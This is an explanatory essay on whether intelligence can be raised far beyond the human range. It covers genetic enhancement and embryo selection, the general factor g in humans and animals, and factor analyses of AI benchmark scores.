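In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose testing any enhancement to the body by asking why, if it would be an improvement, humans have not already evolved it. They call this test the evolutionary optimality challenge. Simple changes have had a very long time to arise and spread by natural selection, so anyone who proposes one should suspect a hidden drawback until they can explain why it didn't evolve. Bostrom and Sandberg think three kinds of explanation can succeed.

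One is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or around 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that needed more energy could be fatal, but in a rich country today its owner could eat more. Large heads made birth dangerous, but surgeons can now deliver babies by caesarean section. These facts support Aaronson's suspicion that the brain is far from the best possible one, and they suggest that a little more brain growth might pass the test. Extra size alone would have only a weak effect, though. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4, so size accounts for only about 16% of the variation.

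Another explanation is that people want things that natural selection doesn't favour. Selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, which is why no one has evolved a convenient way to switch off fertility, though millions of people want one. Greater mathematical talent might likewise be good for a person without producing more children. Bostrom and Sandberg add that anyone proposing such a change must be able to say how it would have reduced survival or reproduction, and must find that drawback acceptable. If no one can identify the drawback, it may turn out to be a serious side effect.

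The remaining explanation is that evolution could not produce the improvement. Living cells cannot make silicon chips, even if a chip in the brain might be useful. Natural selection also cannot reach a good result through a harmful intermediate stage. Humans might be better off with no appendix, but a smaller appendix becomes inflamed more often, so selection may never remove it. Selection is also slow: Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a recessive mutation that improves fitness by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from one in ten thousand people to half the population.

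Drugs that reduce the need for sleep do badly on this test. Sleep does more than save energy, and scientists do not fully understand its other functions, so eating more may not make up for losing it. Other enhancements pass only by moving capacity from one ability to another. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people today might gain from being better at handling abstract symbols, even if that left less of the brain's surface for smell, planning movements or finding the way by landmarks. They also describe stimulants as favouring focused effort over relaxed awareness of one's surroundings. Such an enhancement could be well worth having, but it would make a person better at some things and worse at others, as one would expect if the many-abilities view is right.

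### Adding up ten thousand small effects

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who also works on genetics, makes the boldest case for raising intelligence far beyond the human range. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he argues that genetic variants already present in the human population could combine to produce the mind Aaronson imagined, one that surpasses von Neumann as far as von Neumann surpassed ordinary people.

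Hsu's argument rests on an additive model, in which a person's score is a sum:

score = x₁g₁ + x₂g₂ + x₃g₃ + … + environment and chance

Each g represents the version of a genetic variant that the person has, and each x is the amount that the variant adds or subtracts. In a purely additive model, a variant has the same effect regardless of the person's other variants.

Coin tosses show why such a model allows scores far above any seen so far. If you toss 100 coins, the average number of heads is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. A result of 65 heads is three standard deviations above average, which is rare. A result of 100 heads is ten standard deviations above average, which is possible but so unlikely, at about one in 10³⁰, that people never see it. The maximum, in standard deviations above average, is the square root of the number of coins, so for 10,000 coins it is 100. Hsu estimates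 that about 10,000 variants affect cognitive ability and also gets a maximum of roughly 100 standard deviations above average, while he places von Neumann at perhaps six.

Treating each variant as a fair coin overstates how far intelligence could rise, since Hsu also argues that the harmful version is usually the rarer one. In his example, each harmful version has a frequency of 10%, so an average person carries about 1,000 harmful versions out of 10,000, and someone three standard deviations above average carries about 900. One standard deviation is therefore about 33 variants, and replacing all 1,000 harmful versions would add about 30 standard deviations, not 100. This is still five times von Neumann's lead. Hsu treats the figure of 10,000 as an approximate upper limit because he got it by comparing the genomes of several thousand people, and the background noise in the comparison was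 larger than the signal.

Family studies give some support to the additive model. If the effects of genes add up, relatives' scores should be similar in proportion to the genes they share. Hsu cites IQ correlations of 0.77 for identical twins raised apart and 0.38 for ordinary siblings raised apart, who share about half of their varying DNA. Sexual reproduction also favours variants that help on their own. Each child receives half of each parent's genes, which tends to break up combinations that work only when all their parts are present.

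The model also suggests an answer to Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge. Selection acts very slowly on a variant with a tiny effect, and ordinary reproduction would essentially never bring all the favourable versions together in one person, just as a coin would essentially never land heads 10,000 times in a row.

### What breeders achieved, and what it cost

Plant and animal breeders have long collected favourable variants. In the longest experiment, which began in Illinois in the late nineteenth century, breeders selected maize for high oil content in one line and low oil content in another. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow as saying that after more than 100 generations, the lines differed by about 32 of the original standard deviations and the high-oil line was still improving. The high-oil line rose by somewhat less than 32 standard deviations, because part of the difference comes from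 the low-oil line falling towards zero, but its best plants contain far more oil than any plant in the original field. Hsu also compares wild hens, which he says lay roughly one egg a month, with modern farm hens, which lay almost one a day.

Broilers, the chickens farmers raise for meat, changed even faster. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues in Canada raised strains from 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks the birds weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kg respectively.

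These results are the best evidence that small genetic effects can keep adding up far outside the range where they started. But selection also made other traits worse. The oil in a maize kernel is mostly in the germ, so the high-oil line has larger germs, less starch and a lower grain yield. Fast-growing broilers suffer from lameness and heart failure, and farmers have to ration the parent birds' feed to keep them healthy enough to breed. Laying hens draw calcium from their own skeletons to make shells, so their bones break easily. After a century of selection, breeders keep separate lines for meat and eggs, because birds that grow very fast tend to lay poorly.

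Breeders wanted meat, oil and eggs, and they did not select hard for healthy legs until lameness became expensive. A more careful programme could include more traits, but each would improve more slowly. The same would apply to selecting people by test scores. Abilities that depend on the same genes as the scores would probably rise with them, while abilities that trade off against them could decline unnoticed unless someone measured those too.

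### How far does the straight line go?

The most serious weakness in Hsu's extrapolation is how far it goes beyond the data. In his example, nearly everyone alive carries between 900 and 1,100 harmful versions. Researchers estimate each variant's effect from people in that range, and Hsu then extends the line to zero. A short stretch of almost any smooth curve looks straight, so a straight line could fit the data from living people well even if the gains shrink as the number of harmful versions approaches zero.

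One of Hsu's own arguments for additivity strengthens this worry. He grants that genes may interact strongly inside the body, but argues that the interactions don't show up in population data because the variants are rare. If two variants each have a frequency of 10%, only about 1% of people will carry both. This explains why differences among existing people look additive, but it doesn't show that the effects would stay additive in a genome that differs from all of theirs at hundreds of places at once.

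Hsu can fairly point to the maize and the chickens, where gains continued beyond the original range. But breeders measured each generation before breeding the next, and they could weigh oil or count eggs at any level. Nobody has a test that could confirm a mind was thirty standard deviations above the human average, so anyone selecting that far would have to trust estimates that no one could check.

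Genes also affect more than one trait. One version of the gene for apolipoprotein E, which helps carry fats in the blood, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it seems to protect children against diarrhoea and may help the developing brain (Bostrom and Sandberg's example). Removing it to protect older people might therefore harm children. If most of the rare variants that affect intelligence are slightly harmful mutations that natural selection has not yet removed, replacing them could improve health and several mental abilities together. If many of them persist because they are beneficial in other ways, replacing them to raise intelligence would do harm that is hard to foresee.

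Hsu sums up biology as "linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets", and the word "gadgets" brings him closer to Pinker than one might expect. In this view, people have much the same mental machinery and differ mostly because of small differences in how its parts are tuned. Tuning every part well might produce someone far more capable than von Neumann, but it would not add a part that no human brain has. It would also take thousands of separate adjustments, rather than a larger dose of one drug.

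### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use IVF can already pay companies to compare their embryos' genomes, but the possible gains are much smaller than Hsu's limit. The gains depend on how many embryos the parents have, how much the embryos differ and how accurately a genetic score predicts the trait. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated the maximum gain from selection if the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the general population. The best of 10 embryos would be about 11.5 points above their average, and the best of 100 about 18.8. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds only about seven points because each further embryo is less likely to beat the best so far.

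Actual genetic scores predict much less. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. The result for any one family was so uncertain that the embryo with the highest score would often not become the most intelligent child. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was advertising a gain of more than six points from choosing among ten embryos. If the company is right, it can achieve about half of Shulman and Bostrom's maximum. A child with six extra points would still be well within the ordinary human range. To go beyond that range, people would have to repeat the selection over many generations or edit hundreds of variants in a single embryo, and nobody has done either in humans.

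## Is intelligence one quantity in humans and other animals?

Hsu and the embryo-screening companies treat a person's intelligence as a single number. The case for this goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. At one preparatory school he collected boys' marks in classics, French, English and mathematics, a ranking of their musical talent, and the smallest difference in pitch each could hear. Boys who did well at one tended to do well at all the others. Musical talent correlated at 0.63 with classics but only 0.40 with hearing differences in pitch.

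Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, the positive manifold. Hundreds of studies have found it since, and Kovacs and Conway write in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016) that it may be the most replicated result in psychology. If people who were good with words were usually bad with shapes, some of the correlations would be negative. The American psychologist Howard Gardner proposed that people have several independent intelligences, and he and a colleague worried that a significant correlation among them would undermine the theory. *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (2023) describes a study in which Visser and colleagues tested 200 people on all eight of Gardner's intelligences and found that most of the scores were correlated. Anyone who thinks human abilities are separate therefore has to accept that people who are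 better at one are usually better at the others.

Spearman concluded that all the subjects depended, to different degrees, on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and left the nature of this function for later research. He also thought dissimilar subjects had nothing else in common. Later researchers found that some tests, such as vocabulary and reading comprehension, correlate more strongly with each other than with others, such as mental rotation. Most psychologists now describe test scores with a general factor, g, and several narrower group factors.

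### How to calculate a general factor

Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. We rescale the scores on each test so that their average is 0 and their variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 1. The four tests then have a total variance of 4.

For the first principal component, we need the weights that capture the most variation, with squares that add up to 1. All four tests are alike in this example, so the best weights are equal, at ½ each. The variance of the weighted sum is:

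(½)² × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = ¼ × 10 = 2.5

The four 1s are the variances of the tests, and the twelve 0.5s are the correlations of the six pairs, each counted twice. The result, 2.5, is the component's eigenvalue. Dividing it by the total variance of 4 gives 62.5%, the share of the variation that the component accounts for. With n tests that all correlate at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r. If the four tests were uncorrelated, the eigenvalue would be 1 and the share only 25%.

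Factor analysis separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. In this example, each test correlates at 0.71 with the general factor, because two tests related only through that factor then correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. The factor accounts for 50% of the variance, less than the component, which also includes some variation peculiar to single tests. In actual intelligence tests, g typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021).

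When psychologists rank people by an overall score, any arbitrariness in how the tests are weighted has little effect on the ranking. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which independently designed sets of tests produced g scores that correlated above 0.95. People with similar g scores can still have different strengths and weaknesses, as Geary (2026) notes in *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions*.

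However, finding g adds nothing to finding the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway point out that when all the correlations are positive, it is mathematically certain that one can extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test. Walker's simulated decathletes had such a factor too, although the simulation included no overall athletic ability.

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare a set of thermometers with an economic index. Several thermometers rise together because the temperature has risen, so their common factor measures a real cause. An economic index also summarises many numbers that move together, but it does not cause any company's success. We cannot tell from the correlations alone whether g is more like the temperature or the index.

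### Four explanations of the same correlations

Spearman and the American psychologist Arthur Jensen thought g was like the temperature. Jensen thought that some property of the whole brain, such as the speed of mental operations, affects every ability. He did not mean that the brain has a general problem-solving organ. If he was right, whatever improves this property should improve performance on every test, with the largest gains on the tests that correlate best with g. This explanation offers the most hope that a single change could improve every ability.

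But some changes affect one ability and leave others alone. Kovacs and Conway cite patients whose brain damage harmed their spatial abilities but not their verbal ones, and others with the reverse. They also cite the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, when scores on abstract reasoning tests rose by as much as 15 points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic gained two or three points in half a century. A defender of g can reply that these changes affected narrower abilities and did not affect their common cause. That reply is consistent, but the defender needs an independent way to identify the common cause, and researchers have not agreed on one in more than a century. Kovacs and Conway consider the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variation in g.

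In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the positive manifold does not require a common cause. Suppose a mind consists of 100 small, independent processes, each of which works better in some people than in others. Each test uses a random 50 of them, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 50 work. Two tests share about 25 processes, half of what each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. Four such tests produce the same correlations as in the example above, though only about six processes take part in all four. Ten tests would probably have no process common to them all.

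Bartholomew and colleagues later proved that test scores alone cannot distinguish Thomson's explanation from a single g. If Thomson was right, complex tests should correlate best with g because they use more processes, and an improvement to one process should help only the tests that use it. Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests also correlate highly with g. They also noted that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem closely related, but are often only modestly correlated. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that these findings are robust.

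The positive manifold could also develop as children grow up, if each ability helps the others to improve. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what a new word means. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed this explanation, called mutualism, in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006). They borrowed their equation from ecologists' models of species that benefit one another:

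dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, which depends on genes and environment. The sum runs over all the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a fraction of every other ability's level.

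Suppose there are four abilities, their limits are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, and every M is 0.16. The final abilities then all correlate at 0.5, as in the previous examples, even though the model contains no g. If one person's limit for vocabulary is 10 points higher than another's and they are otherwise the same, the first person will end up scoring about 11.3 points higher in vocabulary and about 2.7 points higher in each of the other abilities. So under mutualism, improving one ability during childhood should also improve the others, but only slightly.

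Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a more specific version of Thomson's idea. In their view, most tests require some of the brain's executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, along with processes specific to words, numbers or shapes, but no single process is common to all tests. Burgoyne (2022) explains that similar tests form clusters because they also share specific processes.

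In this theory, strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. If a puzzle has an executive part and a spatial part, someone who gets through the executive part 50% of the time and the spatial part 90% of the time will solve 45% of such puzzles. Perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 50%, so the executive processes are the bottleneck. Improving them would help with many tests at once, until something else became the bottleneck.

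Kovacs simulated test scores based on the theory and found that a model with a general factor fitted them, even though the simulated people had no general ability. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore recommend reading IQ as an index of specific abilities, as economists read a price index. However, Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not yet specify which executive processes matter or how to measure them.

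### What brains, genes and growing children add

Test scores cannot settle the matter, so researchers have looked at the brain. Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, mapped the white matter of 38,824 adults. In 72 of the 85 brain regions they examined, g was related to how well the region was connected to its neighbours. The relationships were weak, with coefficients averaging about 0.1 on a scale similar to a correlation. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) found that g in 831 young adults depended on several networks and the long-range connections among them. These results make it unlikely that intelligence is located in a single part of the brain. They do not rule out Jensen's view, because a property shared by all nerve fibres would also have effects across the whole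 brain.

Genetic evidence is also mixed. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) compared 20 traits with genetic g, a measure of the genetic influences shared by seven cognitive traits. Fifteen of the 20 were related to genetic g. But for five of the 20, including educational attainment, lifespan and ADHD, the pattern suggested that genes also act through more specific routes than g.

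Studies that follow the same people over time should be the best test of mutualism. Kievit and colleagues tested 563 adolescents and young adults twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies at the start improved more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better at the start improved more in vocabulary. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (2023) argues that this could be a statistical artefact. If two people have the same reasoning score but one has a much larger vocabulary, that person is more likely to have scored below their usual level on the reasoning test. Their reasoning score will tend to rise the next time, even if vocabulary has no effect on it. In 2026 Ren and colleagues reported mutual benefits between learning and reasoning in 160 Chinese schoolchildren, but *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and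 fluid intelligence* (2026) reanalysed simulated data and judged the evidence inconclusive.

Intelligence also doesn't appear to grow as one quantity within each child. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, tested 425 Greek children aged about 4 to 17 twice, a year apart. Different kinds of ability correlated at 0.54 on average, largely because older children are better at everything. Improvements in different abilities over the year correlated at only 0.15. Differences between two scores are less reliable than the scores themselves, so the true figure is probably higher. Still, children who improved a lot in one ability often did not improve a lot in another.

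Researchers have not settled on any of the four explanations, and van der Maas and colleagues think several could be partly right. Tests overlap, abilities probably help one another, and some processes, such as working memory, may matter more than others. In that case, g is a good way to rank people, but there may be no single thing in the brain that we could increase to raise it.

### Could g continue past the human maximum?

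Sarah Constantin asked Pinker whether g would still make sense above the highest human level. She was not suggesting that g could rise to infinity. According to Aaronson, she noted that g correlates with the thickness of the brain's cortex and with other physical traits, so it seems to measure something about brains. That makes her question harder to dismiss than it would be if g only summarized exam marks.

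Pinker thought g was probably an overall measure of how healthy and efficient a person's brain is, but no more worth extrapolating than a car's overall rating or a pentathlon score. He added that if superintelligence meant an enormous IQ score, it would have existed since the 1970s. A few lines of code could remember far more digits than any person, and old AI programs beat people at the vocabulary, analogy and pattern questions in IQ tests, but none of this helped anyone cure cancer.

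The example of the old programs is good evidence against giving machines IQ scores. Testing a person's memory for digits is informative because it correlates with other abilities in people, but we shouldn't expect that correlation in a program written to store digits. Constantin can reply that she was asking about a better brain, in which the abilities might still be correlated.

Kovacs and Conway give a stronger reason for Pinker's caution, which is that g describes differences among people. They write that the last survivor of a meteor collision could still think but would not have g. We can still imagine a person who scores higher than anyone alive, but we cannot assume that the causes of differences among people would take someone far past them all. For example, if low g mostly comes from small faults in the brain, removing every fault would produce an excellent human brain, but there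 would be nothing further to gain this way.

The physical traits are also weaker evidence than Constantin needed. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (2025) found that the association between g and cortical thickness averaged only 0.03 across the cortex, and in some regions a thinner cortex went with higher g. Brain volume correlates more strongly with intelligence. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.24, which it attributes more to the cortex's surface area than to its thickness, and Buchanan and colleagues report about 0.3. At 0.3, people whose brains are three standard deviations larger than average would on average be only 0.9 standard deviations higher in g, which is well within the human range, even assuming the extra volume causes the higher scores.

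Suppose, though, that someone found a way to raise one mental ability far above the human maximum. We can use the correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and maths halves of the SAT to estimate how much the other abilities would rise with it. The best guess for someone's score on one half, in standard deviations above average, is 0.72 times their score on the other. Someone 3 standard deviations above average in maths should therefore be about 2.16 above average in verbal ability. About 95% of people with that maths score would have a verbal score between 0.8 and 3.5 standard deviations above average.

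The correlation may also be weaker among people of high ability. In 1989 Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel grouped people who had taken the Wechsler intelligence tests by ability. The average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 in the lowest group to about 0.4 in the highest. With four tests, that would reduce the first component's share of the variance from 78% to 55%. Some of the fall could have occurred if the tests had too few hard questions, so that the most able people all scored near the maximum. Another possible explanation, from process overlap theory, is that weak executive processes limit all of a person's abilities, while people without this weakness differ mainly in their specific strengths. One version of mutualism, described in *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* (2023), instead predicts that reasoning and school achievement are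 more closely linked among able students, because they gain more from good schooling.

The table extends both correlations in a straight line well beyond any human score, including to the 30 standard deviations in Hsu's more cautious calculation.

| Score on one test | Expected score on the other at 0.72 | Expected score on the other at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.16 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 30 | 21.6 | 12 |

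These figures partly support both Pinker and Constantin. The gap between the two abilities grows with distance from the average, so a mind selected for one superhuman ability would have an uneven profile, as Pinker would expect. But a mind with scores of 10 and 7.2 would still beat everyone alive on both tests, which is enough for Constantin's argument. Weakening correlations therefore make a single number less informative at the top, but they don't prevent all abilities from passing the human maximum. The calculation can't show whether the straight line continues that far, and neither can any human data, because nobody has ever scored 10.

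Exceptional people can have uneven abilities, as the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov does. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, about 2.3 standard deviations above average, while his rank in chess was one in many millions. Alexander thinks it is reasonable to be surprised both that the best chess player in the world did not have a higher IQ and that someone who stood out only for chess had an IQ in the top 1%. Kasparov also differs from other people with the same score in his years of practice, so we cannot infer from his case how chess talent and intelligence are related in general.

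### Mice, whales and two-year-olds

If a general factor exists in other animals, it cannot depend on schooling or test-taking skill. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including mazes and learning to avoid an unpleasant stimulus. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly too, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variation. By the formula above, a 38% share across five tasks corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.2.

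A general intelligence factor found in mice ranks mice against other mice, and comparing species takes different evidence. *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017), by Judith Burkart and colleagues, uses g for differences within a species and G for differences between species. It argues that the evidence supports general intelligence in some other animals, including rodents and primates. One of the studies used as evidence for G, by Simon Reader and colleagues, counted published reports of tool use, innovation, deception, learning from others and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. A single component accounted for about 65% of the variation.

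Arden and Zietsch (2017) objected to Burkart's article in a commentary titled *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. They were also uneasy about ranking species by cognitive ability. Thomson's explanation applies especially to the primate study, because its categories overlap. A chimpanzee that fishes for termites with a stick is both using a tool and extracting hidden food, so the two counts would be correlated even if primates had no general intelligence.

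Alexander is more confident that species can be ranked. He puts humans above chimpanzees, chimpanzees above cows and cows above frogs, and cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel for the view that the order depends mostly on how many neurons each species has. He allows that the length of childhood also contributes and that some species have specialised instincts, such as birds' ability to navigate. Neuron counts have units and a true zero, so they would make an attractive scale if they measured intelligence.

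It is hard to decide which neurons to count. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and an African elephant's about 257 billion. Most of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and only about 5.6 billion are in the cerebral cortex, compared with about 16 billion in a human. Counting only the cortex puts humans ahead of elephants but behind long-finned pilot whales, which have about 37 billion. Birds are also hard to compare this way, because their forebrains have a different layout and pack neurons very densely. A macaw has about as many neurons in the corresponding part of its brain as a macaque monkey does, though its brain is much smaller. Neuron counts still explain a good deal, since animals with very few neurons have never shown anything like a chimpanzee's range of abilities, but they do not reliably rank animals that have many neurons and differently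 built brains.

Other animals also beat people at some tasks. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa briefly showed five numerals on a screen, covered them, and had their subjects touch the covered numerals in numerical order. When the numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu got about 80% of the trials right, and university students about 40%. Ayumu had practised far more, and other researchers later found that people could match him after enough training. Clark's nutcrackers are harder to match, because they hide tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and find many of them again months later, some under snow.

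Adult humans still beat chimpanzees at nearly every other mental task, much as a very strong person would beat a weak one at nearly every test of strength. Two-year-olds are a closer match. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%. The children's lead on a combined test would therefore depend on what share of its problems were social.

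## Do AI systems differ along one dimension?

Spearman's method needs only a group of test-takers and a set of tests, so researchers can also apply it to language models. The models are the test-takers, and the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to score AI systems. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at programming and answering legal questions, their scores will form a positive manifold, as human scores do.

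In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac looked for this pattern in scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They began with 3,862 models and removed near-copies, since including them would have been like testing one person dozens of times. This left 591 models with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests.

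Studies of other models have found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard on which 96 entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks. One model can have several entries, with different settings for how much it reasons before answering. Krakauer used only 19 models and five benchmarks, while *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) used 1,232 models. In all five studies, one factor or principal component accounted for most of the variation.

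| Study | Models or entries | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 90% |

The usual share for human tests is 40 to 60%, so by this measure language models fit the single-scale view better than people do.

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even when the subjects differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks to show that a model's results on five benchmarks can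 predict its other scores with a median error of about four points.

### How unrelated skills can rise together

Progress over time can produce figures like these even if the skills are unrelated. Suppose developers improve two unrelated skills by 10 points a year, so that the average score on each is 40, 50, 60 and 70 in four successive years. Within each year, models' scores on each skill have a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation between the two skills is 0. But the yearly averages have a variance of 125, and the differences within each year add only 25, so the correlation across all four years is 125/150, or 0.83. With ten such skills, the first component would account for 85% of the variance.

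Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend on the range of models each benchmark covers. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which different tests are more likely to rank differently.

Removing the trend lowers the figures but leaves a large common factor. When Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the main factor's share of the variance the benchmarks share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu's result is very uncertain because there are only 96 entries, and the data are consistent with anything from a slight rise to a fall of 33 points. Most of Ilić and Gignac's models were less than a year old, so the trend is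 less of a concern in their study.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The study covered 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, including tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between puzzles was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns allowed for the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. In the standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In a new analysis that included size, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

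Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they flatten out near the top and bottom. An analysis with the rescaling but without size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so size did not split the dominant factor. When Zhu rescaled a different set of scores in a similar way, the main factor's share rose to 92%. The number of factors researchers find therefore depends partly on how they treat the scores.

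Training data are another possible cause. Most developers train their models on much of the same internet text, and a model that has absorbed more of it will do better in many subjects, whether or not it reasons better. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor measures intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned to do.

The choice of benchmarks matters too, because a benchmark is useful to developers only if current models score differently on it. Factor analysis relies on those differences, so it can't detect an ability that every model has, such as writing grammatical sentences, or one that every model lacks, such as tying a shoelace. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) therefore treats the number of dimensions found in benchmark scores as a minimum. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, avoids the problem by defining 18 abilities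 in advance, such as attention and several kinds of knowledge, and rating how much of each a question demands. The team used these ratings to predict which questions 15 models would get right. When a model had answered one question correctly and another incorrectly, the predictions rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 80% of the time, even for kinds of task that the team had held back.

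### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports that a general component accounted for about half of the variance in benchmark scores, and that the second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on the second component tended to be good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognized this combination as typical of Anthropic's Claude. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI.

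Zeng and Papailiopoulos also needed a second number to predict scores as well as possible. It separates programming and handling long documents from web search and competition mathematics. Four of the five models at the programming end were again versions of Claude. However, this second number differs from the one described above, since some agentic tasks fall at opposite ends of the two.

These extra dimensions improve predictions only a little. Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

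The general component may have become weaker since 2024. Krakauer divided models by release date and analysed four benchmarks in each period. The first component's share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven released in the following six months, and 64% for four later models, released as developers began to introduce systems that reason at length before answering. The 64% figure is weak evidence because four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even unrelated tests would often give a first component nearly that large. In a comparison with five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, and this result is more reliable because each period includes seven models.

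Krakauer thinks the correlations weakened because companies first built larger versions of much the same design and then began to specialise. Another possibility is that the tests became too easy. When most models score close to full marks, the remaining differences are small and due more to chance, which weakens the correlations.

Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks turned negative once he had removed the first component, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce that average, though he interprets the result as a set of trade-offs, such as knowledge against programming. The first component is almost a plain average of the five scores, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero. A model above its own average in one subject must be below it in another. Five quantities that vary equally and add up to zero have an average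 correlation of exactly −0.25.

### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce benchmark scores much like today's. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because developers invest in all of these abilities to meet customer demand.

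Some AI systems have been narrow and others general. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised programs at one language task after another. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents without its models becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

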